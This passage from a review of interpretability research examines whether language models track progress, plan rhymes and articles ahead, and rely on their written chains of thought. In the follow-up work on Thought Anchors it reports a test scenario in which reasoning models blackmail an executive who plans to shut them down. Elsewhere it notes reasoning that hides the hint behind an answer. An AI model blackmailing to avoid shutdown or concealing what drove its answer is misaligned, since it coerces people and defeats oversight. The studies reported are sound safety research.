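The added term, α*θW*, is the same in every context, so the intervention gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty. For example, it might favour "answer" over "Wait", which could shorten the reasoning even if the model never used an estimate of its progress.

Interventions at earlier layers avoid this problem because the network still has computation to do. Sun and colleagues steered middle layers as well as late ones. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*, Rufail, Huang and colleagues describe a signal in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models that makes one turn of a spiral over the course of a chain of thought. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for the signal made the output much longer, and changing the speed of the spiral also changed the length. However, replacing the spiral with an artificial one that turned at constant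 speed made the reasoning collapse. Rufail and colleagues conclude that the signal also carries numerical content, so disabling those heads may remove that content as well as information about position.

### "Halfway" and "done"

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes a small example of progress tracking in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers asked the model to "Count to five and introspect deeply". While it counted, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in a readout of its hidden states, though neither was in the prompt or the answer.

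The readout came from a method called the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. To build it, the researchers calculated how a tiny change to a hidden state at a given layer would affect the last layer's hidden states, at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, which gave one matrix *J* for each layer. To read a hidden state *h*, they multiply it by *J*, rescale it and apply the model's usual output matrix:

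lens(*h*) = softmax(norm(*hJ*)*W*)

The words at the top of the list are the ones that this hidden state would make the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context. Because the lens scores every token in the vocabulary, researchers could find "halfway" without first deciding to look for it, as they would have to with a probe.

"Halfway" implies more than a count from the start, because it depends on the end point. Three is about halfway to five but not to ten. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one prompt, the target and the numbers were both visible in the text, and the researchers did not change "halfway" or "done" to see what would happen. They could ask the model to count to ten and check whether "halfway" appears later, or replace "halfway" with "done" partway through and check whether the model stops.

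An intervention would be needed to test whether "halfway" affects the count, because the word could be present without affecting it. In another experiment in the same work, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language appeared in the lens both when the model answered questions about the passage and when it continued the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states changed the answers. For example, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

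The evidence for multi-step reasoning is stronger. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. Further interventions confirmed that these numbers affected the result at those layers. The model completed three steps in order within one forward pass, without writing any of them down.

In a similar test, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in its hidden states changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these replacements produced the intended answer 70% of the time. They worked at earlier layers than replacements of the answer itself, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

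Writing steps down seems to reduce the need for such internal results. The researchers suppressed the ten strongest lens words at each position, leaving out any that the model was about to write. On GSM8K, this harmed the model's answers much more when it replied immediately than when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that the written text stored information that the hidden states would otherwise have had to store.

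### Using a count without reporting it

A model can use information that is not in a form it can report. In 11 passages with lines of roughly equal width, Sonnet 4.5 continued the text and broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions that represent numbers had no effect on the line breaks. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model for the length of a line. In one case it answered "46", which changed to "65" when the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

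A model may keep track of which step it is on without being able to report it. It can also answer "Step 3" by reading the label in its context, so a correct answer doesn't show that it tracks steps internally.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained models to report their progress by writing a percentage at intervals in their reasoning. The best model, a version of Qwen3-4B, had an average error of 16.1 percentage points on mathematics, which was better than estimates from token position and typical length. Its average error on logic and spatial puzzles was 15.7 points. A model could do this task by extrapolating from its earlier reports, for example by writing 40% at token 800 because it had written 20% at token 400. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to half of the earlier reports during training. Their results show that a model can learn to report its progress, but not that it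 could do so before the extra training.

### How far the premise stands

The architecture has no built-in representation of discrete steps, but models learn to represent them to some extent. Hidden states differ between kinds of step even after controlling for wording and position, and a model can compute several intermediate results in order without writing them. The evidence that models count the steps they have written is weaker, because no one has separated this count from text length or shown that changing it changes what the model does next.

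A model could track its steps without planning them. A washing machine records the current stage of its cycle, displays it and uses it to start the next stage, but an engineer planned the cycle. To plan its own steps, a model would have to choose each step based on an outcome it has not yet written.

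## How far ahead models look

A model can choose a step because of a later outcome only if its hidden states already contain information about that outcome. They often do. Probes can partly predict later tokens from earlier hidden states, and on some tasks they can identify a word ten tokens before the model writes it. Whether this counts as looking ahead depends on why the information is there and what the model does with it.

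### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's computation at one position can help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, it computes only what the next token requires, and the result happens to be useful at later positions.

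Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because attention connects positions. When a model predicts the 50th token badly, training also adjusts how it computes the hidden states at the first 49 positions, to make them more useful at the 50th. Wu and colleagues removed this part of the adjustment in a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still leave breadcrumbs, but nothing in its training favours pre-caching. The performance gap between myopic and ordinary models therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

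They first built an artificial task that requires it. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch that is on with probability *p*. If the switch is off, the right answer is *x*ₙ. If it is on, the right answer depends on the ten previous numbers:

*y*ₙ = sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)

A small two-layer network is bad at computing ten sines at once. It does much better if it computes each sine as its number arrives and adds up the stored results when the switch comes on. With *p* at 0.1, the ordinary model's error was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. The ordinary model stored the sines even with *p* at 0.01, when about 90% of them would never be needed.

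On ordinary text, the small model GPT-2 did almost as well with myopic training, which doesn't reward a model for computing information in advance for later tokens. This suggests that GPT-2 does little of this pre-caching, and that its later predictions mostly reuse information it had already computed to predict the next token. Pre-caching mattered more in Pythia 2.8B, a larger model.

Pre-caching is not the same as planning. The model computes the sine of *x*ₙ for use in later answers, but it does so in the same way whatever those answers turn out to be. A plan can also be a breadcrumb, useful for the current word as well as a later one. For example, a model about to write "an accountant" can use a representation of "accountant" to choose the article. That would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, in which a representation of a later word causes both that word and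 a context that fits it.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence that models look ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model picked the most probable token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

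It could have done this by improvising, which would mean writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could have settled on a rhyme first and written towards it. To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word. The researchers then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit":

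1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "it" were active.
2. At the line break, these activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". The model had not yet written any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features made the word "rabbit" itself more probable.

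The imitation is imperfect, so this was only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by changing the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to it changed too. *What's the plan?* quotes one of the new lines, "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains the comparison. The researchers also suppressed both rhymes and injected a feature for "green". This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

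They then injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a silver moon casting "its gentle light". Without injection, the model's second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but each new line leads naturally to its last word, so the injected feature must have influenced the earlier words too.

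These experiments are much stronger evidence than a successful probe, but they show only that the mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either their method missed the features or the model did not plan. They also say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

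### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied a similar method to five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task, choosing between "a" and "an" after phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is", requires a model to look ahead only one word past the article.

Suppose a model is about to write "a" or "an", and would then finish the sentence with "accountant" 70% of the time, "bookkeeper" 20% and "auditor" 10%. To be consistent, it should write "an" 80% of the time (70% + 10%). If a researcher removes "accountant" from the options, "bookkeeper" rises to 67% and "auditor" to 33%, so "a" becomes the better choice. So if the model chooses the article based on the noun it expects to write, suppressing its representation of "accountant" should make "an" less likely.

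The test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The smaller models usually produced the right noun when the researchers supplied the correct article, so they often had the noun available but had difficulty using it to choose the article.

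In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such noun features to zero in sentences that each model had completed correctly, "an" became less probable. Multiplying the noun features by five in sentences the model had got wrong made "an" much more probable, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Changing the noun features in either direction had little effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the default and the noun matters only when the model has to override that default.

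One objection is that the "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, because the two vectors point in similar directions. To test this, the researchers froze all the other features, leaving only the direct effect, which was much weaker than the full effect. Another objection is that "an accountant" might be a single stored phrase, so that the model is only starting a long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "Now there is 1", where a stored phrase is a less plausible explanation.

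*What's the plan?* reports a check on the second objection. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. They then changed a hidden state at the question mark to push the model towards the answer 1. The model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" into the prompt instead, it never wrote "1". The change to the hidden state must have affected the number itself as well as the verb. This was a favourable example, though, and on most questions the same method did not change the number.

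The same study tested "a" and "an" in 23 models, using pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the end of a question made "a" more common in the answer and "an" less common, even in models with about a billion parameters. This is compatible with the failure of the small Qwen models, because a noun can shift the probability of the article without changing which one the model writes.

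### Why the couplet studies disagree

Both of these studies also repeated the couplet experiment on open models, as did Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*. Their headline conclusions seem to conflict:

| Study | Models | Intervention | Conclusion about couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What’s the plan?* | 23, from four families | Push one hidden state from one rhyme towards another | All the models plan, and larger ones plan more |
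| Hanna and Ameisen | 5, all Qwen-3 | Weaken the features for one rhyme and strengthen those for another | Larger models carry the rhyme forward but rarely prepare the line for it |
| Ma and Rui | 14, from three families | Replace one hidden state with the matching one from another couplet | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |

Much of the disagreement is about where in the text to look for a plan. Suppose a first line ends in "fright". If researchers change the hidden state at that word so that it resembles "fear", the model may rhyme with "fear". But this is much like changing the word itself, and a model that generated the second line without a plan, using the earlier word only when it reached the rhyme, would do the same. The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so any information about rhyme there must have come from elsewhere.

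Ma and Rui ran models on a line ending in "fright", replaced the hidden state at either the last word or the line break with the one from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". Swapping the state at the last word changed the rhyme in most models with at least 3 billion parameters. Swapping it at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, which produced the new rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer. The test used only five pairs of lines, so the 95% confidence interval for that result is wide, from 48% to 78%. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, the interval for the line break stayed below about 21%.

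In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. They also did far better than similar probes on ordinary text, which predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency alone. So Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently did not use it.

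Gemma-3-27B seems to copy the rhyme from the last word of a line to the line break partway through the network. Changing the last word had a large effect in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where changing the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the model switched to the new rhyme 57% of the time.

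*What's the plan?* agrees with Ma and Rui about the line break. Changes there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B. The paper's broader claim that all the models plan rests on changes at the last word and on measuring whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme, which Ma and Rui did not do.

To measure this, the researchers took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the last word, hid the first line and had the model fill the gap. All the models recovered the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of this could come from the topic, since a poem about a bird's wing is likely to end in "sing" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. But the researchers also steered models towards a new rhyme without changing the first line. Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring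 above where true joy will sing", and with steering towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the researchers removed the last words of such lines, models recovered the new rhymes about as often as the old ones, which the topic of the first line can't explain.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the same question in a different way and got a mostly negative answer. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme while the models wrote the second line. They then removed the line's last word and steered towards the new rhyme again, both after this line and after the original line. The models reached the new rhyme about equally often both times, so the new line did not seem to lead up to the rhyme. However, the steering may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a real difference. In the larger models, steering did change the middle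 of the line more than random sampling did.

Qwen-3 seems to rhyme more by improvising than by planning. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan. A few words before the end, features that represent being near the end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound then become active and stay active until the model writes a rhyme. When the researchers strengthened the "near the end" features early in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

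The models showed some signs of shorter plans. For example, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected that feature into a children's story, the model wrote that a girl "saw a cat in the night", instead of writing that she saw a cat and started to follow it. Larger models were better at adapting the words before an injected word in this way, but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

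The studies also differ in how specific the planned outcome is. Haiku had features for the word "rabbit", while most of the work on open models concerns a sound such as "-ight", which leaves dozens of possible endings. *What's the plan?* reports attempts to make models choose between "night" and "light". These changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 points in Gemma 3 27B.

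The three studies' findings are therefore mostly compatible. Many models keep information about a coming rhyme, but only a few have been shown to act on it from the line break, and the evidence that they prepare the rest of the line depends on the test. The results vary with model size in all three studies. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of the models tested, so the results may understate what current models do.

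### The horizon in a chain of thought

The second line of a couplet is about ten tokens long, while a chain of thought can run to thousands. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for foresight over these longer distances with a method they call Tele-Lens. They trained probes on the hidden states at each token of a chain of thought to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

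They used two models. One was Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download. The other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, so that its reasoning would be as short and decisive as possible. There were twelve tasks in three groups:

- Step-by-step procedures: finding whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times (parity), finding whether two points lie on the same loop, and finding the largest sum of a subsequence of numbers.
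- Mathematics and logic: GSM8K, MATH, AIME, MuSR and Zebra puzzles.
- Knowledge and reading: CommonsenseQA, MMLU, QuALITY and GPQA.

The parity results are the most striking. The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer near the end of the count, where 0.5 is a guess:

| Digits left to count | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Specially trained model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

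With one digit left, the model has already written the count so far, and the last digit is in the prompt. The answer is only one step away, but the probe finds no sign that the model has computed it. Similarly, in the loop task, the answer becomes readable only after the model has traced a complete path or loop.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" horizon. This fairly describes how the models reach an answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether they plan. Someone counting the coins in a jar doesn't know the total until the last coin, yet may have planned the whole procedure. Similarly, a model can have the goal of finding out whether a count is odd without yet knowing the result. Long parity problems are hard to solve without written steps, so it would be surprising if the result were available much earlier. A task in which the right first step depends on the last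 one, such as choosing a route, would be a harder test for the planning view.

The other two predictions, of later tokens and of the reasoning's length, bear more directly on the course of the reasoning. The probe's five best guesses included the trained model's true next token more than half the time, and the same was true of the token after that. Accuracy then fell with distance, except on tasks such as parity, where the text follows a fixed pattern. The probes were also poor at predicting the length of the reasoning from its first few tokens, except on parity and the subsequence task, where it depends on the length of the input, which is available to the model. The prediction failed on the loop task, where the length depends on the path between the two points.

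By contrast, the probes did better than chance within the first few tokens of reasoning on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which have easier questions. Xu and colleagues think this reflects a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out plan, because the early predictions from the model's hidden states were less accurate than the answers the model gave with reasoning turned off.

The first impression is still reliable when it is strong. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. This removed the reasoning for 16.2% of the CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the parity problems, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The probe, not the model, triggered the skipping. They did not change the early hidden states, so their results don't show whether the first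 impression affects the reasoning that follows.

### Reading a response from the prompt

In 2025, Dong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion after probing hidden states at the prompt for features of the whole response. According to Xu and colleagues, these features included the number of reasoning steps, and the probes' predictions correlated strongly with what the models then wrote.

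The two sets of results can both be right, because much about a response can be predicted from its prompt. A longer parity problem leads to a longer solution, so a probe can predict the solution's length even if the model has no plan for the solution. A better test would hold such cues constant, for example by comparing problems of equal length that need different amounts of work.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the earlier experiments and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the end of the prompt could predict which of the four most common animals the model would choose, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Llama-3-8B, close to the original finding. They then replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from another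 prompt. If these states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal stayed the same.

The swap covered only one position, so it does not rule out a plan. The model could have worked out the same animal again from the rest of the original prompt, which was still there. But the sentences themselves show little preparation. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" had come into a garage. Those words would suit almost any small animal, so a model could choose the animal when it reaches the noun without making the sentence worse.

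### Information about paths not taken

None of the experiments so far shows a model comparing different ways of going on. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives with a method that uses neither probes nor interventions. They trained small models from scratch and had them answer without a chain of thought. A separate network then compressed the hidden states of the whole prompt into a single code *A*, and another compressed the model's final hidden state at a later token into a code *B*. The researchers measured how much one code reveals about the other, a quantity called mutual information:

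*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. If the codes are unrelated, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If each code is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the two codes always match, the total is one bit. Because compression loses information, the absolute values mean little, so the researchers compare them only within a task.

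The prompt's code was informative further ahead in one task than in the other. When the model continued sentences in an artificial grammar, the code was most informative about the next token and only about a fifth as informative about the token ten places after that. In the second task, the model read a list of links between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2, and the code stayed informative along the whole path. On short paths, with two points between start and goal, it was more informative about the second of these points than the first. The second is next to the goal, so the model may have been working backwards.

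Some of this has a simpler explanation. The prompt contains the whole map, which largely determines the path. A code that only summarised the map would therefore contain information about later points, even if the model looked up one link at a time as it wrote.

The comparison between paths is harder to explain as a plain summary of the map. Each map had two correct paths and one decoy that shared no points with them. For maps that a model had solved, the researchers compared how much the code revealed about the unused correct path with how much it revealed about the decoy. In models with ordinary training, the ratio of the first to the second was 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones. All three paths were in the prompt, so a summary should not favour the unused path so strongly.

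The ratio was lower on the long maps, where the models solved only 60%, than on the short ones, where they solved 92%. Models trained to predict several tokens at once solved 85% of the long maps, with a ratio of 1.82. These results fit the idea that models that find paths more reliably also keep more information about alternatives, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent overall difference between the two kinds of training.

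### Results on the four tests

The four tests of planning are whether a system represents a future outcome, acts because of it, compares alternatives and follows through. "Not shown" means researchers looked for evidence and found little or none.

| Result | Outcome | Influence | Alternatives | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored sines | No | No | No | No |
| Couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
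| Couplets, Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Couplets, Qwen-3 | Rhyming sound | Disputed | Not tested | Yes |
| "An accountant", Qwen-3 14B | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Parity answer in a chain of thought | Only after the last digit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Early answer to an easier question | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Animal read from the prompt | Yes | Not shown | Not tested | Not shown |
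| Paths on a map | Yes | Not tested | In part | Not tested |

All the positive results for influence concern a word or sound that the model writes within about one line of text. The results for chains of thought are weaker, partly because they come only from probes, which don't show whether an early impression of the answer shapes the steps.

Two results partly pass the alternatives test. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the path-finding models kept information about a second correct path. The researchers did not test in either case whether the model weighed one option against the other. The path-finding models had no need to, since either path was correct.

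## Whether later text depends on the written plan

A plan in the hidden states may guide a line of verse, but a written plan stays in the context, where every later forward pass can attend to it. Researchers test whether the written plan affects what the model does next by changing the plan and observing the result.

### Influence, description and planning

People often run together three conclusions that such experiments might support:

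- Influence: the text changes the answer.
- Accurate description: the text correctly reports how the model reached the answer.
- Planning: the text sets out a goal or a course of action, and the model acts on it.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a model writes "Sydney has a famous opera house" before it answers. Suppose also that it answers "Sydney" 40% of the time with that sentence in the context and 5% of the time without it. The sentence influences the answer, but it doesn't describe a reasoning process if it only made "Sydney" more likely by mentioning the word. It also isn't a plan, because it doesn't propose doing anything.

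In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a case in which a model's written reasoning influenced its answer but left out what had prompted that answer. They told a reasoning model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and collected 40 chains of thought in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then pasted longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt that had no hint. The more of the chain the model read, the more often it tended to give the wrong answer.

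A sentence can also work as a plan without fully describing the model's reasoning. If a model writes "I will try small cases first" and therefore tries small cases, it has followed a plan, even if the text leaves out the reason for choosing that method.

### Five ways to test the text

The sum 47 + 38 illustrates the main methods. The original text is "Step 1: 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Step 2: 4 + 3 + 1 = 8".

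| Method | Applied to the sum | Result if the model relies on the meaning of Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Ask for the answer before Step 1 | More wrong answers |
| Insert an error | Change "carry 1" to "carry 0" | 75 |
| Paraphrase | "Seven and eight make fifteen, so put down 5 and carry 1" | Still 85 |
| Delete and resample | Remove Step 1 and let the model write something else | A different answer if the new text leads elsewhere |
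| Block attention | Keep Step 1 but stop later positions from reading it | Different probabilities for later tokens |

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used several of these methods on a model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered questions from eight multiple-choice tests, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

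In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it continued from the wrong figure and got 6%, although the question still gave 24%. Since 6% wasn't an option, it chose 4.67%.

Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the exact wording did not seem to matter. The written reasoning could also affect answers without making them much more accurate. It affected answers more on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, than on any other test except AQuA, but raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one percentage point.

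### When a model recovers from an error

More recent reasoning models write much longer chains and often correct themselves. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine of these models at five points in their reasoning and altered the chain, for example with a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from each altered chain. In most conditions, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

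A model has to process a wrong step to correct it, so recovery does not show that the models ignore what they have written. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait", and some kinds of irrelevant or wrong text made the reasoning more than three times as long. The text therefore affected the later reasoning even when the answer stayed the same. The test made recovery more likely because it used only problems that all nine models had already solved and left most of the earlier reasoning in place.

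Unlike in Lanham and colleagues' study, paraphrasing lowered accuracy. The paraphrased chains also led to fewer expressions of doubt. This is some evidence that "wait" does more than imitate human writing, since models seem to check their work less without it. The result also means that style can influence an answer even when the content stays the same.

Other researchers have looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of each answer after every step. The models often went from shifting guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning. Stopping them there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, probes could identify the answer well before the text indicated it.

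*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which covers 56 combinations of model and test, found that late reasoning steps were often padding on questions with simple answers but not on tasks that needed a lot of computation. When researchers cut reasoning short, a right answer may also depend on reasoning that the model wrote after the cut. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes continue reasoning in the answer section after researchers insert the token that is supposed to end it.

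### Thought Anchors

Asking a model for an immediate answer can also hide the importance of a plan, because the model has not yet carried it out. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. In its 13th sentence, the model starts to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gives 419,430 and the right answer, 19. That sentence greatly increased the chance of success when the model could continue reasoning, but asking for an answer immediately afterward would miss this effect.

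To measure the importance of a sentence *S*, the researchers generated two sets of 100 continuations. In one set, the model continued after *S*. In the other, they removed *S* and let the model write a replacement and everything after it. They then discarded the cases in which the replacement meant much the same as *S*, and compared the final answers:

importance(*S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) log [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]

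Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* without the sentence *S*, and *q*(*a*) is its probability with *S*. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with *S* and 40% of those without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance is 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 with natural logarithms. The importance would be zero if *S* made no difference to the probabilities.

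The researchers mainly used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, which gave 20 chains with an average of 144 sentences. They then used GPT-4o to sort the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, and 16% stated or decided on a plan.

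Sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt, or went back to an earlier point mattered more than calculations. When the researchers forced an immediate answer instead, calculations had the largest effect. A model may need a calculation to get the answer, but if it has already chosen the method, it will probably redo the calculation after someone deletes it. A plan sentence can determine which calculations the model does.

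This is good evidence that the written choice matters. Both sets of continuations start from the same text and cached hidden states, so the difference must come from the sampled sentence. But the researchers chose problems that the model solved only some of the time, and the choice of method probably matters more on those than on problems it always solves.

An effect on the answer also doesn't show that the model carried out the plan. Bogdan and colleagues define another score that gives better evidence of this. It is the probability that a particular later sentence appears after *S*, minus its probability when a different sentence replaces *S*. If the model calculated powers of 16 in 90% of continuations after "I will convert to decimal" and in 30% after a different sentence, the score would be 0.6. However, their main comparison of plans and calculations uses only the final answers.

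They also examined how the model attends to earlier sentences as it writes later ones. Pan and colleagues describe a simple case in which an attention head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". In the mathematics solutions, some heads attended mainly to a few earlier sentences, mostly ones containing plans, expressions of doubt or checks of the work. A sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets, so this result is less reliable than the resampling result.

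When the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, the effects on later sentences correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. In the base-16 example, blocking the sentence that introduces a recheck of "20" strongly affected the later sentences that point out and explain the discrepancy. However, blocking attention puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, which may itself disturb the output.

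### Follow-up work

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the attention measure to a smaller model from the same family and also finds that many influential sentences are about planning or self-reflection. This is only a partial replication, because it doesn't repeat the resampling.

Macar and colleagues, who include three of the four original researchers, pointed out that the model may write a deleted plan again a few sentences later, which makes the deletion appear to have little effect. They therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the chain.

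The test used four reasoning models in a fictional scenario. The model learns that an executive intends to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes responds with blackmail. By the original measure, all types of sentence mattered about equally. By the stricter measure, plans such as emailing the executive a threat mattered more, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect. Those statements also usually disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them.

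In the same work, handwritten sentences intended to discourage blackmail had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. Earlier tests with artificial edits may therefore have underestimated how much models depend on their reasoning.

### Hidden states taken from a chain

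In 2026 an experiment seemed to show that most of the words in a chain of thought are unnecessary. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models solve 25 types of task, including arithmetic, logic and film recommendations. They used the following procedure for each question:

1. The model wrote a chain of thought, and the researchers saved the hidden state at each token from a late layer.
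2. They gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and replaced the hidden state at the end of the prompt with one of the saved states.
3. They repeated this for every saved state and sorted the states by whether the model then gave the correct answer.
4. They averaged each group and subtracted half of the "wrong" average from the "right" average to get a direction.
5. They ran the direct prompt again and rotated its last hidden state to point in that direction, once, before the model wrote anything.

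| | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direction for that question | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
| Average direction for the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

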